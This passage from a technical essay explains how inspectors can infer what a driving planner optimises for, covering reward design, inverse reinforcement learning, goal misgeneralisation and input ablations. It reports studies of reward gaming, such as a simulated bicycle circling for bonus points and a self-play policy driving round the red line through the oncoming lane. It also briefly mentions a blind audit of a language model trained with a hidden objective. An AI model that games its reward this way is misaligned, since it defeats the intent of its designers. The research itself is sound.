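| + text, matching and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

With the text reward alone, the explanations got better grades but matched the car's path less often. The matching reward reversed that, and the safety reward accounted for most of the fall in close encounters. These results are stronger evidence than the formulas because they show how each reward affected a trained network. Much larger models may respond differently.

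These rewards compare paths with recorded data. NVIDIA has since announced AlpaGym, a reinforcement learning framework in which the model drives in a simulator and a learned traffic model controls how other cars respond. It comes with default reward functions that developers can replace. The traffic model is also part of the objective, because forcing a merge brings no penalty if the simulated drivers always brake.

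Whether training appears to improve a planner can depend on the simulated controller. Zhu and colleagues ran Qwen-Drive on 288 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. With a controller that tracked the plan approximately, training raised the score by 0.136 and cut road departures from 66 to 27. When the simulator moved the car exactly along each plan, training lowered the score by 0.388 and increased road departures from 26 to 111. In an earlier run with exact playback, 83 per cent of the trained planner's plans included slowing down within the next second, but the next plan tended to replace the slowdown with a higher speed. The researchers suspect that the tracking controller hid variations that mattered under playback, but they did not isolate the cause.

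### Choosing the scorer's mistakes

Choosing the highest-scoring of many proposals also tends to favour paths whose scores are overestimated, because each predicted score is the path's true score plus an error. With more proposals, the largest error is likely to be larger. If the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the largest of 100 averages 2.5 standard deviations, and the largest of 1,000 averages 3.2.

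This does the most damage when the scorer is less accurate on unusual paths, even if its errors average zero on both ordinary and unusual ones. Suppose 90 of 100 proposals are ordinary paths with a true score of 0.90, and the scorer's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.02. The other ten are unusual paths with a true score of 0.60, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.20. The highest prediction for an ordinary path will be about 0.95. Each unusual path has about a 4 per cent chance of a prediction above that, so the planner chooses an unusual path in roughly a third of scenes.

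Scorers may well be least accurate on odd paths. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) points out that a competent planner's proposals overlap heavily and rarely collide, so a scorer trained only on them sees few examples of bad driving. Gagvani and colleagues tried to make their scorer more robust by shifting points on each path by up to ten centimetres and training on the shifted paths. But they chose the shifts that most increased the predicted error, whereas the dangerous mistake for their planner is predicting too low an error.

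When tested, scorers often miss the best path. The path chosen by Gagvani and colleagues' planner ranked 16.7th of 50 on average, where random choice would give 25.5. The scorer in *Improving While Deployed* (2026) picked the candidate closest to the human's path, out of 133, only 12 per cent of the time. Some of these misses are harmless, because the second-best path may be a few centimetres from the best. Failures, where the chosen path scores zero, matter more. In *DriveTTO*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched around the original proposals and checked each change against a path they had kept. On average, they found a path with a nonzero score in 51 per cent of the scenes where the planner had scored zero. The overall rate of zero scores fell less, from 1.63 to 1.13 per cent, because the search also caused new failures.

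Some planners deliberately search for paths with high predicted scores. In *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) treat the scorer as a reward. Their software samples variations on the proposals, keeps those with the highest predictions and samples again around them. This improved benchmark results for seven planners, so searching hard doesn't always select paths that the scorer has overrated. It can still select paths that are worse in ways the score doesn't measure. Zhu and colleagues found that the candidates with the highest predictions gained on the official PDM score while their direction compliance fell. *CLOVER* (2026) warns that maximising predictions without restriction can exploit the scorer's errors, and its developers instead train the proposal generator towards a set of good paths.

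The record should include any such search, along with the number of candidates and the version of the scorer. Engineers can retrain a scorer in under an hour while the rest of the planner stays frozen. They can also change its predictions by suppressing internal features, as in *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026). Two cars with identical path generators may therefore choose different paths.

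### Data as part of the objective

Training minimises an average, so the number of scenes of each kind acts as a weight:

average loss = Σ (share of scenes of this kind) × (loss on this kind)

If one scene in 10,000 has a railway crossing, a five-metre error at every crossing adds half a millimetre to the average. A one-millimetre improvement on all the other scenes would outweigh it. If engineers raise the share of crossings to one in 100, the same error adds five centimetres, so crossings have a hundred times as much weight in the objective, even though its formula is unchanged.

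Filtering scenes also changes what training rewards. *NAVSIM* removes scenes where holding a constant speed and heading scores above 0.8, because they are too easy. It also removes scenes where the human driver scores below 0.8, mainly to exclude faulty annotations. The second filter also discards scenes where the person drove sensibly and the score was wrong, which are the scenes where imitation would have disagreed most with the score.

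For the reasoning data in *Alpamayo-R1*, engineers picked clips with a clear driving decision and balanced them across scenario types. Human annotators discarded clips with illegal or unsafe driving. For reinforcement learning, the engineers favoured scenes where the model's probabilities disagreed with the reward, and mixed in a similar amount of randomly sampled data.

Labelling rules can directly affect the reasons a model gives. Under the quality checklist in *Alpamayo-R1*, annotators should prefer the immediate cause of a manoeuvre. For example, when a car is not first in the queue at a red light, they should cite the stopped vehicle ahead rather than the light. If a model trained on these labels never mentions the light in such scenes, the checklist may be the reason.

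Models such as GPT-5 automatically generated most of the explanations for the recorded drivers' decisions, like braking, and none came from the drivers themselves. The models received the six seconds of driving that followed to identify the decision, and were instructed to look for causes in the two seconds before it. The text objective thus rewards agreement with another model's account of what a driver did.

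Pre-training adds pressures from outside driving. Alpamayo-R1's backbone had already trained on 3.7 million question-and-answer samples about the physical world, and some of its driving examples contained reasoning copied from DeepSeek-R1, a language model. Its developers then added material from fields including healthcare, retail and logistics. If the finished planner slows for a person in a hospital gown, the cause may be data that no driving engineer selected.

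### One record, several networks

A complete record shows which behaviours training encouraged, roughly how it weighed them against each other, and which it neither rewarded nor penalised. For instance, Alpamayo-R1's path reward has no term for traffic lights. If the model stops at them, it must have learned this mainly from human driving, explanatory text or pre-training.

Training runs with the same record can still produce different planners. The NAVSIM researchers trained the TransFuser planner three times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. The overall scores were close, at 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4. But the first network kept better margins from other vehicles, passing the time-to-collision test in 94.2 per cent of scenes, compared with 92.8 per cent for the second. It also left the road more often, staying on it in 91.3 per cent of scenes, compared with 92.8 per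 cent. An inspector could not have predicted these differences from the training objective.

Planners can also differ in ways that no score shows. The three planners that stop gently behind the lorry have the same loss in that scene, although each stops for a different reason. If few training scenes have a red light and no lorry, the lorry is a likely shortcut, but only the trained network's driving can show whether the network learned to use it.

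## Inferring an objective from how the car drives

An inspector who has watched a planner stop at a hundred red lights can look for a reward that would make each stop the best choice. This method, called inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from behaviour to reward. It requires no access to the network's parameters, so outsiders can try it on any car they can watch. However, many rewards fit the same driving, even with unlimited recordings, and some of them would lead to very different behaviour on an unfamiliar road.

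### Many rewards fit the same driving

The method treats driving as a series of steps. At each step the car is in a state, such as 50 metres from a red light at 40 kilometres an hour. It takes an action, such as braking gently, which leads to a new state with some probability. A reward function gives each step a number, and a discount factor γ of at most 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. It is optimal for a reward if its choices always satisfy this inequality:

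reward now + γ × expected future reward ≥ the same sum for any other action

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out all the rewards that satisfy these inequalities for a given policy. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because it makes every action equally good and so fits any driving. To choose among the rest, they suggested taking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This selects a single reward, but the driving is no evidence for it over the others. The method could infer a strong preference for stopping in a planner that has only a slight one.

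Even an inspector who rules out trivial rewards has a large family left. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to change a reward without changing the best policy. Give every state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

extra reward = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In a simple example with three states, a car approaching a red light can either stop at the line and cross on green or drive straight across on red. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), and the potentials are 0 on the approach, 8 at the line and 0 on the far side of the junction.

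| Step | Original reward | Extra reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach → stopped at the line | 0 | 8 − 0 = 8 | 8 |
| Stopped at the line → across on green | 2 | 0 − 8 = −8 | −6 |
| Approach → across on red | −4 | 0 − 0 = 0 | −4 |

Under both rewards, stopping and then crossing earns a total of 2 and running the light earns −4, so the best policy is the same. But an inspector who recovered the shaped reward and read it line by line would conclude that crossing on green is worse for this planner than crossing on red.

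The extra rewards cancel because the car loses whatever it gained on entering a state when it leaves that state. Bonuses that don't cancel in this way can change the best policy. Klassen (2016), a set of lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses a point at every step but gets three for each step in the right direction. The bicycle then earns more by riding in circles than by arriving. In 1998 two researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards a goal without penalising it for moving away, and it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

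Reward shaping like that in the table doesn't affect forecasts of how the car will drive, because the original and shaped rewards have the same best policy on any road. But it can mislead an inspector who reads the reward as a list of what the planner optimises for.

### Goals and errors

If the car drives through a red light, its planner may give progress more weight than stopping, or it may give stopping great weight but have failed to detect the light in low sun. So far the inspector has assumed that the planner always takes the best action for its reward. Without that assumption, the inspector can explain any behaviour by adjusting either the goal or the errors they attribute to the planner.

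Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as a reward R combined with a decision procedure p that turns the reward into actions, mistakes included:

p(R) = observed behaviour

For any reward, one can prove that some decision procedure fits the observed behaviour. One such procedure ignores the reward and reproduces the recorded driving. Reversing both the reward and the procedure also leaves the behaviour unchanged. For example, a car that rewards collisions but always picks the lowest-scoring action drives exactly like one that penalises collisions and picks the highest-scoring action.

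Preferring the simplest explanation, which is the usual remedy, doesn't rule out the reversed pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The reversed pair needs a program of about the same length, because reversing the reward and the procedure takes very little code. Some of the absurd pairs are probably even simpler than a sensible account of a person's goals and biases. This part of the argument depends on the choice of programming language, and they concede that it fails in contrived ones. Watching the car on more roads doesn't help with the reversed pair either, because both pairs predict the same driving on every road.

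The inspector therefore needs something other than behaviour to narrow down the possible errors. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing mainly about people, and an inspector has more evidence to use with a trained network. If training rewarded avoiding collisions, the network is very unlikely to be seeking them and failing every time. The inspector can also test for particular errors, for example by running the planner at the same junction in the same low sun with no other traffic. If it stops there reliably, it can probably detect the traffic light, and a failure to stop when it is behind another car needs a different explanation.

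### What different observations can determine

How much of the reward an inspector can recover depends on the kind of data they have. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what would remain uncertain even with an infinite amount of each kind.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The best actions in every state | Any change to the reward that keeps those actions best |
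| How often a noisy policy takes each action | Shaping, and shifts of reward between possible outcomes of one action |
| Recorded drives of that noisy policy | The same, and the reward for any step the car can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of driving | Only the reward for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons between any two stretches | Also the scale of the reward, and in some environments the relative sizes of rewards |

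It may seem odd that noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones. The result assumes that the noise follows a known rule, in which G is the total reward of a stretch of driving and β sets how consistent the choices are:

probability of preferring B to A = exp(β·G(B)) / (exp(β·G(A)) + exp(β·G(B)))

With β = 1, a preference for B in 73 per cent of comparisons means that B is worth 1 point more than A, and 95 per cent means about 3 points more. A preference for B every time would show that B is worth more, but not by how much.

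Alpamayo's plans vary from run to run, so an inspector can generate a thousand for one scene and count how many stop. But the counts may not follow the rule. If 90 per cent of the drivers in the training data stopped at a certain kind of junction, a network that imitates them well will stop in about 90 per cent of its plans there. The formula would turn this into a preference for stopping worth 2.2 points, although it only reflects the proportion of cautious drivers in the data. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results depend on the data having come from the process that the method is based on.

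Engineers can infer the objective more directly when the planner has a separate scorer. They can give the scorer any two paths, including ones the car would never take, and compare the scores. This shows how the scorer ranks the paths, which is more than they could learn by watching which path the car chose.

Shifting reward between outcomes matters most when conditions change. Suppose that on a dry road, braking late stops the car before the line nine times in ten and slightly over it once in ten. A sensible reward gives 1 point for stopping before the line and 0 for sliding over it, while a perverse one gives 0 for stopping before the line and 9 for sliding over it. Both make late braking worth an average of 0.9, so dry-road driving can't distinguish them. On a wet road, where the car slides over half the time, late braking is worth 0.5 under the sensible reward and 4.5 under the perverse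 one. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever new conditions change what an action leads to, data from the old conditions put essentially no limit on the reward there.

### Observing the planner in several environments

One possible remedy for this problem is to change the conditions deliberately. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish ambiguity that no experiment could remove, such as whether the reward is in dollars or cents, from ambiguity that a better experiment could remove.

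In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. The path sometimes passes through another square, y, and the agent's behaviour in this maze cannot show whether y is also rewarding. When the walls are moved so that the agent needs at least 11 steps to reach x and at most 4 to reach y, it goes to y. This shows that y has a reward and gives some indication of its size relative to x's.

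If the experimenter could make any action lead to any state, very few experiments would be enough to infer the rewards. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states. It then compares every other state with a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. For 100 states, about 21 experiments are enough to place every reward within 1 per cent of the full range. No inspector can rearrange a real road like this, but Amin and Singh also studied an experimenter with a limited choice of environments. At each stage, this experimenter picks the environment that would eliminate the most candidate rewards in the worst case.

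The test used a ten-by-ten grid with one square worth 10 points, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 points, on average, on the square it misjudged most. Choosing a series of mazes to rule out candidate rewards worked well for identifying the actual reward.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an exact formula for the ambiguity. They assume that the agent is slightly random in a known way, with λ setting how random, and that it takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s). Every reward that fits then has this form:

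reward(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

Here v can be any function that gives each state a number. With 100 states and five actions, the reward consists of 500 numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the agent's behaviour supplies only 400 independent numbers and leaves 100 free. Observing the same agent in a second environment supplies more equations, which determine the reward up to a single added constant if the two environments differ enough. If the environments are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

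This is consistent with the result on shaping. Cao and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state and action, so a shaped reward that fits one environment generally fails in another. If the reward may also depend on the next state, a shaped reward still fits however the road changes, so no experiment of this kind can detect the shaping.

A second environment also has to differ in a way the planner can detect. If engineers reduce the grip of a simulated road but the camera images still show dry tarmac, the planner will produce the same plans. The cars will move differently, but the inspector will learn nothing new about the reward. Neither of these positive results resolves the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because both assume that the inspector knows how the agent turns a reward into actions.

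### Finding scenes that separate rival objectives

It is more practical to start with a few rival objectives and find scenes in which they lead to different driving, because nobody could list every state of a real street, let alone calculate a reward for each. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such scenes "distinguishing", and gives an example from a game in which the agent must use keys to open chests and is rewarded only for the chests. An agent that pursues chests and one that also values keys behave much the same when there are three keys and ten chests, but when there are ten keys and three chests, the agent that values keys makes long detours to collect them.

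The rivals should come from the training record where possible. For a planner at traffic lights, three plausible ones are:

- obey the light: never cross the line on red
- follow the car ahead: keep a safe gap and otherwise match its movement
- make progress without collision: go as far as possible without hitting anything

Imitation could have taught either of the first two rules, since human drivers usually stop when the light is red and the car ahead has stopped. Progress without collision is close to what the original PDM score rewards, because that score ignores traffic lights. On a single-lane road, the three objectives lead to the following behaviour:

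| Scene | Obey the light | Follow the car ahead | Progress without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, car ahead stops | stops | stops | stops |
| Green light, car ahead drives on | crosses | crosses | crosses |
| Red light, car ahead runs it, junction empty | stops | crosses | crosses |
| Red light, car ahead runs it, traffic crossing | stops | crosses | stops |

Nearly all ordinary driving resembles the top two rows, so even a million kilometres of it might not show which objective the network has. When the car ahead runs the light at an empty junction, a network that obeys the light will drive differently from one that follows the car ahead or one that tries to make progress. If there is crossing traffic, those last two will also drive differently from each other.

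The inspector should write down the predictions before the first run, including what counts as stopping. For instance, the car might have to come to rest before the line in at least 18 of 20 runs. Otherwise, if the car slows to walking pace and rolls over the line, the inspector can easily interpret that as support for whichever objective they already favoured.

Suppose each objective, if correct, produces its predicted behaviour 90 per cent of the time, and the three start out equally likely. If the planner stops in both of the scenes where the car ahead runs the light, the probabilities become 89 per cent for obeying the light, 10 per cent for progress without collision and 1 per cent for following. These figures assume that one of the three objectives is correct. A planner that stops at the empty junction but crosses in front of traffic matches none of them, which suggests either a serious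 error or an objective missing from the list.

The inspector should vary the junction, the weather and the vehicle in front. Twenty runs of one scene with different random seeds are not independent evidence, because a quirk of that junction may affect them all. If the planner crosses behind lorries but stops behind cars, for example, the lorry may be hiding the light, so the test should include a version in which the light stays visible. Each scene should also begin before either vehicle has slowed, to rule out the ego-status shortcut.

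Engineers can learn more by changing a scene gradually than by comparing a single pair of scenes. For example, they could shorten the gap between crossing cars from eight seconds to two in small steps. A planner that obeys the light should stop every time, and one that follows the car ahead should cross every time. One that optimises for progress should switch from crossing to stopping as the gap shrinks, and the gap at which it switches gives an estimate of how much collision risk it accepts to avoid waiting. Engineers can compare this estimate with the break-even risk implied by the training reward.

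### An objective or a bundle of habits

A planner that follows the car ahead through a red light may have a goal or only a habit. Researchers disagree about whether trained networks have goals at all, and some of the best evidence comes from games.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in an unfamiliar situation the agent keeps its skills but behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward. A car that smoothly followed a lorry through a red light would be an example.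 An agent that gets stuck or moves aimlessly has instead lost its skills, as when a car stops in the middle of an unusual junction because it can't handle it.

More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. A small number of scenes in which the car ahead runs a red light might similarly change what a planner learns. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept relying on the location until the area that could contain the cheese was quite large.

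An agent that ignores the coin and runs to the end of the level looks as if it has a goal, but "keep moving right and jump over things" would also describe it. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares two explanations of a recorded path:

p(path | agent) = Σ prior(R) × probability of the path if the agent pursues reward R

p(path | device) = Σ prior(d) × probability of the path under fixed rule d

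They applied it to a small grid. One policy always went to where the goal had been in training, even from new starting points, and the test gave a 99.99 per cent probability that it was an agent. Another policy had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, and the test gave it 7 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments and that it is hard to choose sensible priors over objectives. The test also classifies only behaviour, so a network could pass by storing a good response to every square without representing a goal.

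Another CoinRun result is evidence that the trained system did not have a single internal goal. The system had two outputs, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was highest when the character stood beside the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made the wall passable, the character went through it in all 114 trials. It would have stayed at the wall if the actor had been choosing moves to reach the positions the critic rated highest. A motion planner with a path generator and a scorer could have a similar mismatch, so testing the scorer alone may not reveal what the generator has learned.

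The evidence on the other side comes from looking inside networks. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box stuck for good, so planning matters. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent with no built-in planning algorithm. They found plans in its activations, and altering those plans changed what the agent did. The plans emerged during training when the agent began to play better with extra time to compute.

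In a similar case from chess, Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network of the engine Leela Chess Zero without its usual search software. They made a small change to the board, then copied activations from the changed position into the original one, one square at a time. Activations on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. Cutting the connections that carry information about later moves also had a large effect, and they could predict the third move of a line from the activations. They did not test whether the network compares different lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, depending on the position.

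However, a network can look ahead and still act on habit. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes 8,648 chess puzzles that Leela's network solved in its middle layers but got wrong in its final output. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions. In 87 per cent of the puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the correct move with a quieter one. The researchers traced these errors to a preference for safe play in the late layers. When they counteracted that preference, the network solved 72 per cent of the puzzles. A driving network may likewise have both an objective and a set of habits. It could work out that a gap is safe but brake out of habitual caution, or work out that a gap is unsafe but follow the car ahead anyway.

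Chess and Sokoban reward looking ahead unusually strongly, so these findings may not apply to driving. A planner that outputs several seconds of future positions is not necessarily looking ahead, because a network could produce a whole path from memory, just as it could a single steering command. Better evidence would be activations that represent the outcome of a manoeuvre the car does not make, such as how close it would come to a cyclist if it overtook now. Engineers could then alter that predicted distance and check whether the plan changes in the right direction, including in scenes unlike the training data. They could also test whether extra computation improves plans specifically in scenes that need foresight, since an improvement everywhere might only mean smoother paths.

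In planners with a scorer, engineers built the selection step as an optimiser. It is still uncertain what the scorer has learned to predict, and whether the generator leaves out paths that would have scored better.

### Testing the inspection method

An inspector's conclusion about what a planner optimises for is hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. One option is to test the inspector's method on planners trained with different, known rewards.

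Apple's GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025, is suited to this. It trains driving policies by self-play, in which many copies of a policy share the simulated roads and learn from the consequences. *SHRED* (2026) describes it as a single network that drives in different styles according to settings it receives as input. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe a similar system they built on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu, and give its full reward. Each waypoint is worth 0.25 points. The penalty for running a red light varies at random between 0 and 1 from one simulated driver to another, as do the penalties for collisions and leaving the road, and the network receives these numbers as inputs. A red-light penalty of 0.05 cancels a fifth of the reward for one waypoint, and a penalty of 1 cancels the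 reward for four. The researchers confirmed that changing the numbers produced the intended variety of driving.

This allows a simple test in which one engineer sets and hides the penalties, and an inspector estimates them from the driving alone. The inspector also predicts what the car will do in new scenes, because two different sets of penalties might produce the same behaviour in every scene already tested.

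A result from Tartu shows how an inspector could infer the wrong objective. Sisask and colleagues evaluated their policies with the red-light penalty at its maximum, yet one policy committed many red-light violations on a standard benchmark. An inspector who counted these would have inferred a weak penalty. The researchers reviewed 110 of the violations and estimated that in about 84 per cent, the light changed after the car had crossed the line, which the benchmark counts as a violation but the training reward did not. In the other 16 per cent, the car drove round the red line through the oncoming lane, where the line did not extend. The policy was avoiding the penalty as written, and an inspector who had not seen the reward would be unlikely to consider "avoid the red line" as an alternative to "obey the light".

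The policy could have learned the detour as a habit during its 57 years of simulated driving, so the detour does not prove that it plans. Even here, the inspector knows only the training objective for certain, not the learned one.

When the collision penalty is 0.5 or more, a collision also ends the drive, so the car can earn no further reward. Policies with penalties of 0.49 and 0.51 may therefore behave quite differently, and a method that assumes behaviour changes smoothly with the penalty would misjudge both.

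These policies are also much simpler than large motion planners. Sisask and colleagues' policies have about 600,000 parameters and receive the positions of nearby objects instead of camera images. *Pictura* (2026) partly closes the gap with a simulator that renders a view of the road for each car and also gives each car its reward weights. *SPACeR* (2025) notes that self-play can lead to driving unlike a person's, so a method that works on these policies might not work on a planner trained on human recordings. Engineers could address this by recording the drives of a policy with a known reward and training a second network to imitate them. The inspector would then examine the imitator, and the engineers could check whether the method recovers the original reward or a shortcut that the imitator learned instead.

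A blind audit is a harder test, in which one team trains a model with a hidden objective and another team has to find it without knowing what to look for. Marks and colleagues ran one on a language model in 2025. For driving, the first team might train a planner to ignore red lights only when it is following another vehicle. They would mix it with planners that have no planted objective, so that the audit also measures false alarms. Auditors choosing from eight possible objectives for each of four planners would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of guessing all four correctly. Letting some auditors inspect the network's parameters while others see only its driving would show how much the parameters help.

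## Finding which inputs the plan depends on

An inspector who can run the network doesn't have to wait for a revealing scene. They can change one input, such as the front camera image or the car's reported speed, keep the rest fixed and measure how far the plan moves:

effect of an input = average distance between the original plan and the plan after the change

Researchers call this an ablation when the change removes the input altogether. The inspector should first run each scene several times unchanged, because the plans of a model like Alpamayo vary from run to run. If repeated runs differ by 0.3 metres, and blanking a camera also moves the plan by 0.3 metres, blanking it probably had no effect. Reusing the same random numbers in both runs removes most of this variation.

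Engineers can alter an input to a trained planner to test whether that planner uses it. They can also train a second planner without the input and compare the scores, but this tests whether a planner needs the input to do well on the benchmark. One planner could depend heavily on its cameras even if another, trained without cameras, does well on the same benchmark.

### Causal confusion

In imitation learning, giving a network more information can make it drive worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn from recordings of a human driver. One receives an image of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network with the full image can predict braking from the light and ignore a pedestrian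 ahead. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so the network may never start braking.

The car's recent path can have the same effect as the light. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which two networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one with the car's past path as an input and one without. The network with the past path predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity of 0.83 compared with 0.99 (lower is better). But when the networks drove, it covered about half the distance the other network did and averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely.

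As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it could plan from any subset. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets. They then chose among the subsets by letting the network drive, or by asking an expert what to do in situations where planners using different subsets disagreed. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues demonstrated the method in simplified environments with a deliberately added misleading cue. The paper concentrates on one common case, the copycat problem, in which an imitator repeats its previous action.

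Researchers still disagree about what causes these failures. Some attribute them to covariate shift, in which the network's own driving takes it into situations missing from the training data. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each case has so far needed its own fix or an expensive supply of expert corrections, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another.

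### Speed in place of cameras

In 2024, Li, Yu and colleagues found that a planner did not need camera input on nuScenes, then a standard dataset for open-loop tests. For their paper *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, they trained a small network on only the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turn, plus a driving command such as "turn left". They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two camera-based planners that also received ego status.

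| Planner | Average position error | Plans that hit another road user or object | Plans that cross a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego status only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |

The car drives straight in 73.9 per cent of the data, so continuing its present motion is usually close to what the human driver did. The researchers added the kerb measure because the usual scores barely penalised leaving the road. On this measure, both camera-based planners did better than a planner using ego status alone.

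With blank images, VAD could no longer detect any objects, but its average position error rose by only nine centimetres. Li and colleagues concluded that its planning was largely unaffected. But collisions and kerb crossings both rose by half or more, so VAD was using the cameras for something that average position error hardly measures.

### The target-point shortcut

Navigation inputs can also provide a shortcut. In the CARLA driving simulator, many planners receive target points, map positions in the centre of the lane about 30 metres apart. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) compared two versions of the TransFuser planner, one trained with target points and the other with simple commands such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84 per cent of each route on average and never strayed far from it. The version with commands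 completed 56 per cent and went off route 0.86 times per kilometre.

To find out why, the researchers forced the car out of its lane. The planner with target points then aimed straight for the nearest one. This usually brought the car back to the lane centre and erased its steering errors, which explains the high completion rate. But if the next point was round a corner, the planner cut the corner and drove into the opposing lane. TransFuser also outputs a map of the road, which was fairly accurate even while the planned path left the road it showed.

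The researchers traced part of the problem to a stage that discarded the positions of image features by averaging them over the whole scene. Replacing that stage with one that kept them raised route completion to 93 per cent and roughly halved collisions with fixed objects. Training on shifted and rotated views then cut those collisions by another factor of five. More recent planners don't need target points to score well. *MAPLE* (2026) lists results for Bench2Drive, a benchmark in CARLA, where the planner HiP-AD scores 86.8 with commands and SimLingo scores 85.1 with target points.

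### When the change itself misleads

If an altered input is unlike anything in the training data, the network's response may reveal little about normal driving. Li and colleagues set the speed reported to VAD to 100 metres per second, or 360 kilometres an hour. The planned position after three seconds was 306 metres from the recorded one, which they took as a sign that VAD relied too heavily on ego status. But a car at that speed would travel about 300 metres in three seconds, or 264 metres under hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, so the plan was reasonable given the impossible input. Their smaller changes are more informative. Raising or lowering the reported speed by half produced an average error of 3.2 metres.

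Setting an input to zero can be just as misleading, because zero may be a meaningful value. For a target point, (0, 0) can represent the car's own position. In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) zeroed the inputs to a Baidu planner one at a time, on short routes in CARLA.

| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.3 |
| Detailed route | 20.6 |
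| Target point | 32.6 |
| Traffic-light states | 49.7 |
| Features from cameras and lidar | 51.7 |
| Current speed | 88.6 |
| List of obstacles | 94.9 |

The scores after zeroing either the route or the target point suggest that each is indispensable. When the researchers instead moved one of them to a different place, the car's behaviour hardly changed. They had to move both together to redirect the car. The two tests give different results for how much each input matters, so an inspector who ran only one would be wrong about what the other shows.

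Redundant inputs cause a different problem. Zeroing the obstacle list lowered the score by less than half a point, but the planner could still detect obstacles from its cameras and lidar. When two inputs carry the same information, removing either may have no effect even if the planner depends on that information completely. Redundancy also affects tests that add an input. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) gave a front camera to planners that already received descriptions of the scene and found no consistent gain, although three of five planners improved on NAVSIM.

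Engineers can reduce these problems by increasing the change gradually, or by replacing an input with one from another recording, which at least looks normal by itself. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a three-billion-parameter VLA with images that were blurred, shuffled or removed, among other changes. Some changes had little effect on behaviour, while others strongly affected safety, and the pattern differed between open-loop and closed-loop tests. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses a more targeted method, which removes only the object mentioned in the model's reasoning and compares the effect with that of blanking the cameras.

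### Harder benchmarks

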